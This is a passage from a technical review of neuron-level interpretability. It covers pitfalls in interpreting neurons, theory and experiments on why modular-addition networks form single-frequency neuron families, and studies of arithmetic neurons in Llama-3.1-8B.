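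A match between the main frequencies of the activations and output weights doesn't by itself single out the neuron axes, as the earlier pair of neurons shows. Suppose h₁ adds a wave of frequency 14 to the logits, h₂ adds an equally strong wave of frequency 41, and we rotate the axes by 30 degrees. One new coordinate has three quarters of its variance at frequency 14, and its output weights contain the same three-to-one mixture. Its main frequencies match even though it mixes both neurons. The main frequency's share of the variance therefore has to be high in both the activations and the output weights.

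### Ablation with matched controls

Removing a family tests whether the network depends on it, but removing almost any large group of neurons will do some harm. The simplest control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This can still mislead, because a family of unusually active neurons may do more harm when removed for reasons unrelated to its supposed feature. Researchers can instead remove enough other neurons to cause the same overall damage, then check whether removing the family does more harm to the specific ability it is supposed to support.

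Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used both controls in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied neurons whose pre-activation, the sum that enters the activation function, has a distribution far from a bell curve. In three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they chose the most unusual 1% of neurons in each layer and set their negative pre-activations to zero. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons harmed text prediction much less. They had to change between 20% and 50% of each layer to cause the same harm with the least unusual neurons. Only the change to the unusual neurons greatly reduced accuracy on grammar tests, so the harm to grammar wasn't just a side effect of worse text prediction.

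One can also test whether a family is specific to its feature by using neurons selected for other features as controls. *Multiple types of navigational information are independently encoded in the population activities* describes recordings from the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in navigation. Position decoding worsened faster when the neurons left out were those with the most information about position than when they were chosen at random. Leaving out neurons chosen for their information about speed or direction had about the same effect as leaving out random ones. This tested what one can decode from the recordings, not what the brain uses, but the same control would work in an ablation.

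Ablation also has to target a whole family, because the remaining members can largely make up for the loss of one neuron.

### Ignoring negative activations

A neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero under ReLU, but usually not under GELU or SiLU. GELU turns −0.5 into −0.15 and −3 into −0.004, so two inputs that both give a neuron a negative pre-activation can still have different effects on the next matrix's output. The results of Kong and colleagues also show that it is a mistake to judge whether a GELU or SiLU neuron is active by the sign of its pre-activation, as many researchers do.

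Kong and colleagues examined the pairs of similar inputs that one neuron in a 1.4-billion-parameter model separated most. The pairs mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the top ten, both pre-activations were negative. Looking only at positive values would have missed most of what this neuron distinguished. In the three larger models, which have gated MLPs, Kong and colleagues changed only the gate's pre-activation. A full description of a neuron in these models also has to include the up projection.

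### Judging a neuron by its strongest activations

The 20 strongest examples for the "prime factors" neuron left out most of what it responds to. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron responds to a rare feature with a strength of 10 and to an unrelated, common one with a strength of 4. If the rare feature occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the common one once in 100, a million tokens will contain about 100 examples of the rare feature and 10,000 of the common one. The top 20 will all show the rare feature, even though the common one accounts for 99% of the tokens that activate the neuron.

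This mistake can make even a rotated layer look clean. Zhou and colleagues show a direction in a rotated copy of AlexNet whose strongest examples all seem to be heads, but over the whole dataset it matched heads less well than the best single unit did. Sampling from the full range of activations would reveal such mixtures. For neurons whose activations can be negative, that range includes the lowest values. In biology, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* similarly reports that many neurons in the visual area V4 respond in a graded way to images between the ones that activate them most and least.

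### Forcing clusters onto a continuum

Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, even if the data contain none. For example, the neurons in one modular-addition family often have phases spread evenly around a circle. An algorithm set to return four groups would cut the circle into four arcs, and the average response in each arc would look like a distinct type of neuron. The boundaries would be arbitrary, and would probably move if the user reran the algorithm from a different starting point or requested five groups. Real groups should have gaps between them and differ in some property the algorithm didn't use. The families that Nanda and colleagues found pass this second check, because the output weights fall into the same groups as the activations.

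Sorting neurons by their largest frequency produces groups even if the neurons don't form real families. Frequencies, unlike phases, are whole numbers, so two pure neurons either share a frequency or don't, but the mixture of frequencies in a neuron can vary continuously. With p = 113, sorting 512 random neurons this way would produce about 56 "families" of roughly nine neurons each. The evidence for families is that, at least in wide networks, most neurons have nearly all their variance at one frequency and few are intermediate mixtures.

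## Why a neuron in modular addition settles on one frequency

The symmetry argument explains why the neuron axes are special, but not why most neurons in a wide modular-addition network end up with a single frequency. Researchers have looked for the cause in the arithmetic that the activation function makes possible, the preference for small weights that weight decay introduces, and how training proceeds from random starting weights. The proofs about small weights and about training use the same piece of algebra.

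### What one neuron can contribute

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied an MLP with one hidden layer, no biases and the activation function x². Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first input, v for the second input, and w for the possible answers. For inputs a and b, the neuron adds this amount to the logit of answer c:

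(u_a + v_b)² w_c = u_a² w_c + v_b² w_c + 2u_a v_b w_c

The first two terms each depend on only one input, so they contain no information about the sum. The useful part is the last term, where squaring multiplies the two inputs' weights together.

Now suppose that all three lists are waves of the same frequency k. Writing ω for 2πk/p, we have

u_a = cos(ωa + θ_u), v_b = cos(ωb + θ_v), w_c = cos(ωc + θ_w)

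A product of three cosines is a sum of four cosines. If the phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, the last term becomes

½[cos(ω(a + b − c)) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2θ_w) + cos(ω(a − b + c) + 2θ_u) + cos(ω(b − a + c) + 2θ_v)]

The first cosine, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), is the score that the algorithm needs, and it doesn't depend on the phases. The other three do, so they can cancel across neurons with different phases. If θ_u + θ_v differed from θ_w by an angle δ, the first cosine's value at the right answer would fall from 1 to cos δ.

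Eight neurons per frequency are enough to cancel all the unwanted terms. The expansion of cos(ω(a + b − c)) has four products of three sines or cosines, and two neurons can compute each product because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

This shows that single-frequency neurons are useful, but not that a network would do worse with mixed ones.

### The margin argument

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the right logit and the wrong ones widens. A network can widen the gap by making all its weights larger, but weight decay penalises this. Together, cross-entropy and weight decay favour networks that get a wide gap from a small amount of weight.

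The margin is the smallest gap, over all p² pairs of inputs, between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. Morwani and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Wei and colleagues, which establishes that as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest margin possible for its total weight.

They measure total weight by the L2,3 norm. To compute it, they take the length of each neuron's full list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root. Cubing suits this network because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight. For a given total weight, one large neuron therefore produces the same output as several smaller copies of it.

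This reduces the problem to single neurons. A neuron's score is the amount it adds to the correct logit minus the average amount it adds to the wrong ones, averaged over all input pairs. Scores add up across neurons, so if the network's norm is 1, its average gap is at most the score of the best neuron of length 1. The gap reaches this bound only if every neuron in use has the best possible shape. The margin can't exceed the average gap, so if some combination of best-shaped neurons makes all the gaps equal, that network has the largest possible margin, and any other network with the same margin must also consist of best-shaped neurons.

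To find the best shape, let U_k, V_k and W_k be the amplitudes of frequency k in the three lists. The score is proportional to

Σ_k U_k V_k W_k cos(θ_u,k + θ_v,k − θ_w,k)

while the budget limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Suppose a neuron divides its budget equally between two frequencies. Each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together give only 71% of the score of a single frequency. With n frequencies, the score falls to 1/√n, which is 13% if a neuron uses all 56 frequencies at p = 113. The best neuron therefore has one frequency, equal amplitudes in its three lists, and phases that match.

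The gaps are all equal if the network uses every frequency equally. The sum of cos(2πkd/p) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 when d = 0 and −½ for every other d, so every wrong answer gets the same score. With eight neurons per frequency, using every frequency takes 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113.

The theorem holds for any prime p > 2 and any width of at least 4(p − 1). The largest possible margin for an L2,3 norm of 1 is

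√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

In any network that reaches the maximum margin, every neuron in use has a single frequency and phases that satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, and every frequency has at least one neuron. The network needs every frequency because all the wrong answers must have equal logits. For a given pair of inputs, the logits then form a single spike at the correct answer on a flat background. A spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts, and each neuron can supply only one.

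Morwani and colleagues checked this by training networks with 500 neurons on the full table for p = 71. With x² activations and a small L2,3 penalty, almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and the margin approached the predicted maximum. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, that share was around 90%. In both cases, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

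For ReLU neurons, the ordinary sum of squared weights replaces the more unusual L2,3 norm, because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by four instead of eight. The reduction to single neurons still works. The theorem doesn't give the best shape for a ReLU neuron, but the 90% figure suggests that it is close to a single wave, though not exactly one.

### A solution without frequencies

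Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network of the same kind that gets every pair right without favouring any frequency. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b). In the first neuron, u is 1 at a and zero elsewhere, v is 1 at b and zero elsewhere, and w is ¼ at the right answer and zero elsewhere. The second neuron is the same except that v and w have the opposite sign. When the input is exactly (a, b), the two neurons together add

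(1 + 1)²/4 − (1 − 1)²/4 = 1

to the right logit. If only one of the inputs matches, both squares equal 1 and the contributions cancel. If neither matches, both are zero.

This network is a lookup table, and it would work just as well if the answers were random. A list with one nonzero entry has the same amplitude at every frequency, so the neurons are as far from single-frequency as possible. The construction needs 2p² neurons (25,538 for p = 113), but a network that wide could implement either the lookup table or the single-frequency solution. So neither the task nor the activation function forces neurons to have a single frequency.

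The lookup table needs more weight than the single-frequency solution to reach the same margin. Even if we scale it to make the best use of a fixed amount of weight, its margin at p = 113 is about 7.6 times smaller than the maximum. This ratio grows roughly with the square root of p, so single frequencies have a larger advantage at larger moduli.

The margin theorem compares finished networks. It doesn't show that training will find the one with the largest margin, and it assumes that the training data include the whole addition table.

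### Competition between frequencies

He et al. analysed the training itself. They also used x² activations and the full addition table, but they started with small weights, used no weight decay, and gave a and b the same input weights. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer a probability close to 1/p whatever its neurons do, so each neuron's gradient depends almost entirely on its own weights. The frequencies within a neuron also change almost independently of one another, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

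For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its amplitude in the input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. He and colleagues derive these approximate equations:

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

Under a third equation, D moves towards zero. The growth rates contain products of amplitudes, so frequencies with larger amplitudes grow disproportionately fast. For example, suppose two frequencies both have D = 0 and α = √2 β, and one starts with amplitudes 10% smaller than the other's. By the time the larger amplitudes have grown a hundredfold, the smaller ones have grown only about ninefold, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 12.

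Phase matters because of the factor cos D. A frequency with mismatched phases grows slowly, and if the mismatch exceeds 90 degrees, it shrinks until the phases have moved closer together. He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch will, with high probability, dominate the others. In their simulations with different starting amplitudes, a larger amplitude also helped a frequency win. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random starting weights largely determine the winner.

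This account doesn't depend on weight decay, but it is closely related to the margin argument. While the weights are small, reducing the cross-entropy is approximately the same as increasing the average gap, the quantity Morwani and colleagues maximise. That gap is a sum of products of three amplitudes, so concentrating on one frequency helps during training for the same reason as in the finished network. The training account also explains which frequency each neuron ends up with.

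The starting weights also appear to determine a neuron's final frequency with a more realistic activation function. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) compares a GELU network trained on the full table with a simplified model of its training that starts from the same weights. The simplified model's prediction matched the final main frequency for 93% of the neurons that the paper counts as valid.

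The equations hold only while the weights are small. He and colleagues found that the x² activation often makes training unstable, because a few neurons whose phases start well aligned outgrow the others. ReLU networks train more reliably, but a neuron that starts with only frequency k picks up small amounts of 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples in its input weights. The gradient's push towards the r-th multiple is roughly 1/r² of its push towards k. The square-shaped weights that Swaroop found contain the same multiples, which could account for some of the missing 10% in the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues.

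Weight decay matters more when the network sees only part of the table. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 with strong weight decay. By the time it had fitted the training pairs, competition had given each neuron a main frequency, but there was still noise at the others. The network got an unseen pair (a, b) right if it had trained on (b, a), but failed on all the other unseen pairs. Over the following steps, the main frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the noise at the others, and the network began to generalise.

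### How many families form

In the p = 23 network that He and colleagues trained on the full table, all 11 frequencies appear, whereas Nanda and colleagues found only 5 of the 56 possible frequencies at p = 113. Competition within neurons explains the first result. If each of 512 neurons settles on a frequency at random, each frequency gets about 47 neurons, and almost certainly none is left out.

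But the same reasoning fails for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained. It also had 512 neurons, so if they had settled on frequencies independently, each of the 56 frequencies would have had about nine neurons, with less than a 1% chance that any frequency would be missing. Some were missing, so the neurons can't have settled independently.

The learned embedding is probably the main reason. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron has its own weight for every number from 0 to p − 1, so it can develop any frequency regardless of what the other neurons do. In the transformer, all the neurons receive the numbers through one shared embedding, and no neuron can easily use a frequency that the embedding lacks. Frequencies might therefore compete within the embedding much as they do within a neuron. A frequency that more neurons use would get a larger gradient in the embedding,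 making it easier for other neurons to use. This mechanism is an inference, but it fits McCracken and colleagues' finding that MLPs with a learned embedding use only a handful of frequencies.

The larger modulus doesn't seem to be the reason, because Morwani and colleagues found all 35 frequencies at p = 71 in networks without a learned embedding. Their ReLU network had a small penalty on squared weights, so weight decay doesn't always reduce the number of frequencies. But weight decay was much stronger in the transformer, which also trained on only 30% of the pairs.

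A network also gains little from more frequencies once it has a few. He et al. measured this with hand-built networks of 128 neurons for p = 23, keeping the size of the weights fixed. Guessing would give a loss of 3.14. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 0.00000003 with eight. Using all 11 gave the lowest loss, but the improvement after the first few was so small that even mild weight decay might outweigh it.

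The diminishing returns come from the cross-entropy loss. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) instead analyses networks trained with squared error on the full table, whose hidden units multiply their inputs' weights directly. If the starting weights are close to zero, these networks learn frequencies greedily, and each frequency lowers the loss by the same amount, 1/p of its original scale.

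### A neuron that never settles on a frequency

However, training does not always give a neuron a single frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana proves this for a network with just one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. For every prime p ≥ 5, the probability that the neuron approaches a single frequency is less than 1, even if it is active on at least one pair at the start. It can fail to do so in two ways.

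The neuron can die. Suppose it is active on only one pair, and its output weight for that pair's right answer is lower than its other output weights. Its activity then makes the prediction worse, so training reduces the activity to zero. No pair activates the neuron after that, so its weights stop changing.

The neuron can also memorise one pair. If its largest output weight is for the right answer, training makes it respond more and more strongly to that pair. The loss on the pair falls to zero, while every other pair keeps a loss of ln p, the same as guessing. This neuron closely resembles the ones in the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built, so training can produce such neurons from some starting points.

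In the simplest version of each case, all three lists of weights end up flat except at one number (for the memorising neuron, after rescaling). Excluding the constant part, each frequency has a share of exactly 2/(p − 1), which is 50% for p = 5 and under 2% for p = 113. For p = 3 there is only one frequency, so the question doesn't arise.

The proof only requires that these starting conditions have positive probability, which may be tiny. Both constructions start with a neuron that is active on exactly one of the p² pairs. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the chance of this is at most about 5% for p = 5 and less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ for p = 113. Other starting points could fail too, so the overall failure rate could be higher than these figures.

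The counterexample shows that gradient training on modular addition is not enough to give every active neuron a single frequency. It doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or the analysis by He and colleagues, which uses x². A single neuron can't solve the task, because it scores the same answer highest for every pair that activates it. In a wide network, a dead neuron would contribute nothing, and the others could still form families.

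Both failures depend on the region where ReLU is exactly zero. Memana extends the dying-neuron result to smooth activation functions with such a region, and to ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. The question remains open for softplus, which is positive everywhere. The proofs also don't cover GELU or SiLU, or training with momentum, Adam or small random batches.

### Other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In this group, unlike in modular addition, the order of the two elements matters.

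The counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For addition modulo p, frequency k assigns to the number a the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle 2πka/p. Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles.

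Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups. According to Morwani and colleagues' description of the findings, the networks turn the inputs a and b into matrices R(a) and R(b) and multiply them. They then give each answer c a logit proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹. At the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For a rotation matrix, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is twice the modular-addition score.

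The margin argument extends to many groups whose representations use real numbers. In a wide enough network with the largest margin, each neuron's weights belong to a single irreducible representation. Morwani and colleagues confirmed this in a network with 2,000 neurons trained on the reorderings of five objects. For this group, the argument also predicts that every irreducible representation will appear except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. For some other groups, it predicts that only a subset will appear.

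A neuron that belongs to one representation can be less constrained than a neuron with one frequency. The largest irreducible representation of the reorderings of five objects uses 6 × 6 matrices, so a neuron that belongs to it still has 36 free numbers in each list of weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, from June 2026, proves that, during training from random starting weights, each neuron almost surely approaches one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). It also proves that the matrix describing the neuron's weights there approaches rank one, which leaves a 6 × 6 matrix with 11 free numbers instead of 36.

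This proof covers any finite group and its result holds with probability 1, whereas the counterexample shows that a ReLU neuron can fail. They are compatible because the proof uses x² as its activation function, which has no flat region where a neuron could stop learning. The proof also keeps each list of weights at a fixed length while the neuron's representation emerges, and analyses the full table.

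### The learning rule and the size of the families

The results so far mostly concern which frequency a neuron has, but the training procedure also affects how many neurons the network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the pairs for p = 31. They changed the learning rule, by which they mean the optimiser and the method that computes each neuron's learning signal.

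They measured how many neurons in the first hidden layer were in use from the lengths ℓ_j of the neurons' output weights:

effective number of neurons = (Σ_j ℓ_j)² / Σ_j ℓ_j²

The effective number of neurons is half the layer's width if half the neurons have equal output weights and the rest have none. With Adam, it was about 154 of 256, and 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's input weights to the same length, without changing its direction. The effective number rose to 254. The network still used the same Fourier algorithm, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

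The explanation is that weight decay competes with the gradient separately in each neuron. When a neuron's gradient is small, weight decay dominates the update and its weights shrink. To test this, Sager and colleagues rescaled each neuron's weight decay without changing the gradients, and this also brought nearly all the neurons into use. Equalising the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to weight decay fixed had almost no effect. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports a similar pattern in GELU networks, where weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero while a few grew.

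Sager and colleagues call the larger circuits distributed in a different sense from a feature being distributed over many neurons. Their measure counts the neurons in use and doesn't show whether each one has a single frequency, so a layer could score close to 256 with either perfectly clean families or thoroughly mixed neurons.

Most common optimisers gave small circuits. Besides Adam, these included RMSProp and Lion, which depend on the neuron axes, and Muon and Shampoo, which don't. Every optimiser that generalised led to the same Fourier algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't depend on Adam's preference for those axes. Some other optimisers, such as one that uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training pairs but got almost none of the unseen pairs right. Those networks kept much more weight in directions that didn't affect the training outputs, which weight decay would normally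 remove. This agrees with He and colleagues' evidence that weight decay matters when part of the table is missing.

The size of a family therefore partly reflects how the network was trained, which complicates ablation. When Sager and colleagues removed the most damaging neuron at each step, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary network and after 61 in the one with equalised gradients. When they removed the neurons with the smallest output weights first, the ordinary network could lose 62% of its neurons before accuracy dropped below 90%, while the other could lose only 20%. The spare neurons were still useful for learning a new task. The ordinary network learned subtraction in 640 epochs, while the other needed 1,540.

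The same effect appears in a language model with 30 million parameters. Training it with Adam and a penalty on squared weights left 24% of its MLP neurons nearly unused. Balancing the weight decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's predictions. Training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, left 0.9% nearly unused.

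## Neuron families in language models that do arithmetic

Researchers have found neuron families in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, that resemble those in the small networks from the modular-addition experiments. Those networks only add, so they can use every neuron for it, whereas a language model learns addition from text along with everything else, and there is no obvious reason why training would dedicate neurons to it. The families make up a tiny part of one layer, and researchers disagree about how to describe the model's other arithmetic neurons.

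### Waves that suit decimal numbers

The waves in language models are easier to describe by their period, the distance after which a wave repeats. In the network that adds modulo 113, a wave of frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.1. The waves in language models have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it depends only on the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

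Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described the residual-stream vector for a number a as a weighted combination of a and the sines and cosines of a at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they called this a generalised helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on one sum and inserted the vector for a number from another sum. The real vector raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.3, and the fitted helix by up to 7.2.

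They propose that the models add by turning these circles, much as the small transformer does. Adding along a straight line alone would require extreme precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

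*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this kind of Fourier structure is universal in language models' number representations. But finding this structure in the residual stream doesn't show that individual neurons produce it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

### From August to February by way of 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced this step to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it, which would be addition modulo 12, the task the small networks learn.

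The evidence comes from distributed alignment search, a method for finding the part of the residual stream that carries specific information. It trains a small set of perpendicular directions so that copying the activity along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. For example, if the directions carry the starting month, copying the activity from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

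On the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps of the starting point and of the number of steps worked 93% to 99% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. This MLP therefore performs much of the computation that combines the two inputs.

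Feucht and colleagues then copied activity along the answer directions from one task to another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both answers are September, so the model hadn't yet wrapped the sum around at 12. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February.

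The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. When it failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result. Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how the conversion works.

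### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector d_j with the 16-dimensional subspace that carries the answer to an addition problem. They measured the overlap

ω = (length of the part of d_j inside the subspace) / (length of d_j)

The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would have an overlap of about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 (0.2%) exceeded a threshold of 0.4, which was set by eye. The same procedure with the other tasks' subspaces gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of these were among the original 28.

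They then set the 28 neurons to zero, or kept them and set all the other neurons in the layer to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, for steps of up to one full cycle in the calendar and clock tasks.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |

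Removing the layer's other 14,308 neurons did far less harm than removing these 28, so the damage isn't just a general effect of ablation. The result was less clear for some wordings. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model got 39% right, and it did slightly worse with only the 28 neurons (20%) than without them (23%).

The small number of neurons is evidence that the neuron axes are special. If the layer were randomly rotated, each coordinate's output vector would mix thousands of the original ones. Its overlap with the subspace would then be close to the layer's average, and almost certainly no coordinate would reach 0.4.

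Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the problems with the same sum. This revealed families of neurons whose average activation rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increased. The researchers separately trained linear probes to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the sine and cosine of the sum at each period. Every neuron's output vector overlapped most with the directions for its own period. Grouping the neurons by their output vectors alone recovered the same families.

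Nanda and colleagues found the same match between activations and output weights in the small transformer. In Llama, the selection method doesn't explain the match. It favoured neurons that write to the answer subspace, but this subspace carries several periods, so the method could also have selected neurons that mix them.

### How a family represents a sum

The output vectors of a family lie largely in one plane, where a sum corresponds to an angle. Each neuron adds its output vector multiplied by its activation, and the total points at roughly the right angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. In the period-5 plane, each increase of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees, so 22 should be at the same angle as 2, 144 degrees. The expected angle is 72 degrees for period 10 and 36 degrees for period 20. Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' vectors for this question, and the totals pointed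 close to the expected angles.

No single family can identify the sum. If the sum is 22, the period-20 family can't distinguish it from 2, 42, 62 or 82, and the period-50 family can't distinguish it from 72. But 22 is the only number below 100 that fits both families. The shorter periods make the answer more precise, because neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart at period 100 but 180 degrees apart at period 2. When Feucht and colleagues set just the two period-2 neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

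A family here can be smaller than in a ReLU network, which needs at least three neurons to reach every angle. Gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so two are enough if their output vectors aren't parallel. At period 2 the only angles are 0 and 180 degrees, which lie on one line, and the two period-2 neurons have nearly parallel output vectors (cosine similarity 0.997) and activations of opposite sign. The period-5 family has six neurons.

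The addition formulas require multiplying waves, and the gated MLP also provides a more direct way to do this. On the hours task, the gate responded mainly to one input and the up projection mainly to the other in 17 of the 28 neurons. In one period-5 neuron, for instance, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up projection responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neuron's activation depends on the product of these two responses.

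The SiLU on the gate distorts this product, but a second neuron can correct it because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. If two neurons have the same output vector but opposite gate weights and opposite up-projection weights, their activations add up to

SiLU(g) × u + SiLU(−g) × (−u) = g × u

If g is cos(wa) and u is cos(wb), the pair computes cos(wa)cos(wb) exactly. A second pair could compute sin(wa)sin(wb), and subtracting this from the first product gives cos(w(a + b)). Gated neurons could do the calculation this way, but it isn't known whether the model's neurons pair up like this. Feucht and colleagues suggest only that dividing the inputs between the gate and the up projection helps the model multiply them. The other 11 neurons don't divide the inputs as clearly on the hours task, and none of the 28 divides them that clearly on ordinary addition.

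### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic neurons as separate rules of thumb. It covers Llama3-8B doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 1,000. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the second half of the network to do its part of the calculation. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, when a number matches a pattern of digits, or when the two inputs are equal.

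Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems that fit the heuristic. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the model combines many simple heuristics, each of which slightly raises the right answer's logit, rather than following a single robust algorithm or memorising answers.

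Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons when a problem is written in symbols, words or Python code. They ranked each model's neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons greatly weakened the right answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

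They also took problems that the largest model, Llama-3-8B, solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The model therefore seems to use much the same neurons in every format and to fail when it doesn't activate them correctly.

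The heuristic labels were less stable than the neurons. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Many labels overlapped because one neuron can have several, so they don't divide the neurons into separate families as the periods do.

### Neurons for the last digit

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) include a case study of addition in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they estimated every neuron's contribution to the answer by multiplying its activation by a gradient that measures how strongly the answer depends on that activation.

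They then looked for neurons whose contributions identified the last digit of the sum. They scored neurons by AUROC, the probability that a neuron contributes more to a randomly chosen sum with a given last digit than to a randomly chosen sum without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. Scores near 0 are as informative as scores near 1, because the neuron's contribution is then reliably lower for that digit. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999.

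As a check, Arora and colleagues repeated the search for remainders after division by every number from 2 to 9. A search that could find a good neuron for any property would also find neurons for remainders after division by 3 or 7. This one found none, and the scores for divisors that share no factor with 10 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from the last-digit neurons, it found only one neuron for whether the sum was odd or even and one for multiples of 5. There were also neurons for the tens digit, but their patterns were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the sum's approximate size instead.

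### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All these accounts find that a small share of MLP neurons in the middle and later layers does most of the arithmetic, and that many of these neurons follow the decimal system. Arora and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same kinds of features in MLP neurons.

But they don't necessarily all describe the same neurons. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are all in layers 19 to 31, so none is among the 28 in layer 18. The 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues selected might include many of the 28, but the two groups studied different versions of Llama and chose neurons in different ways.

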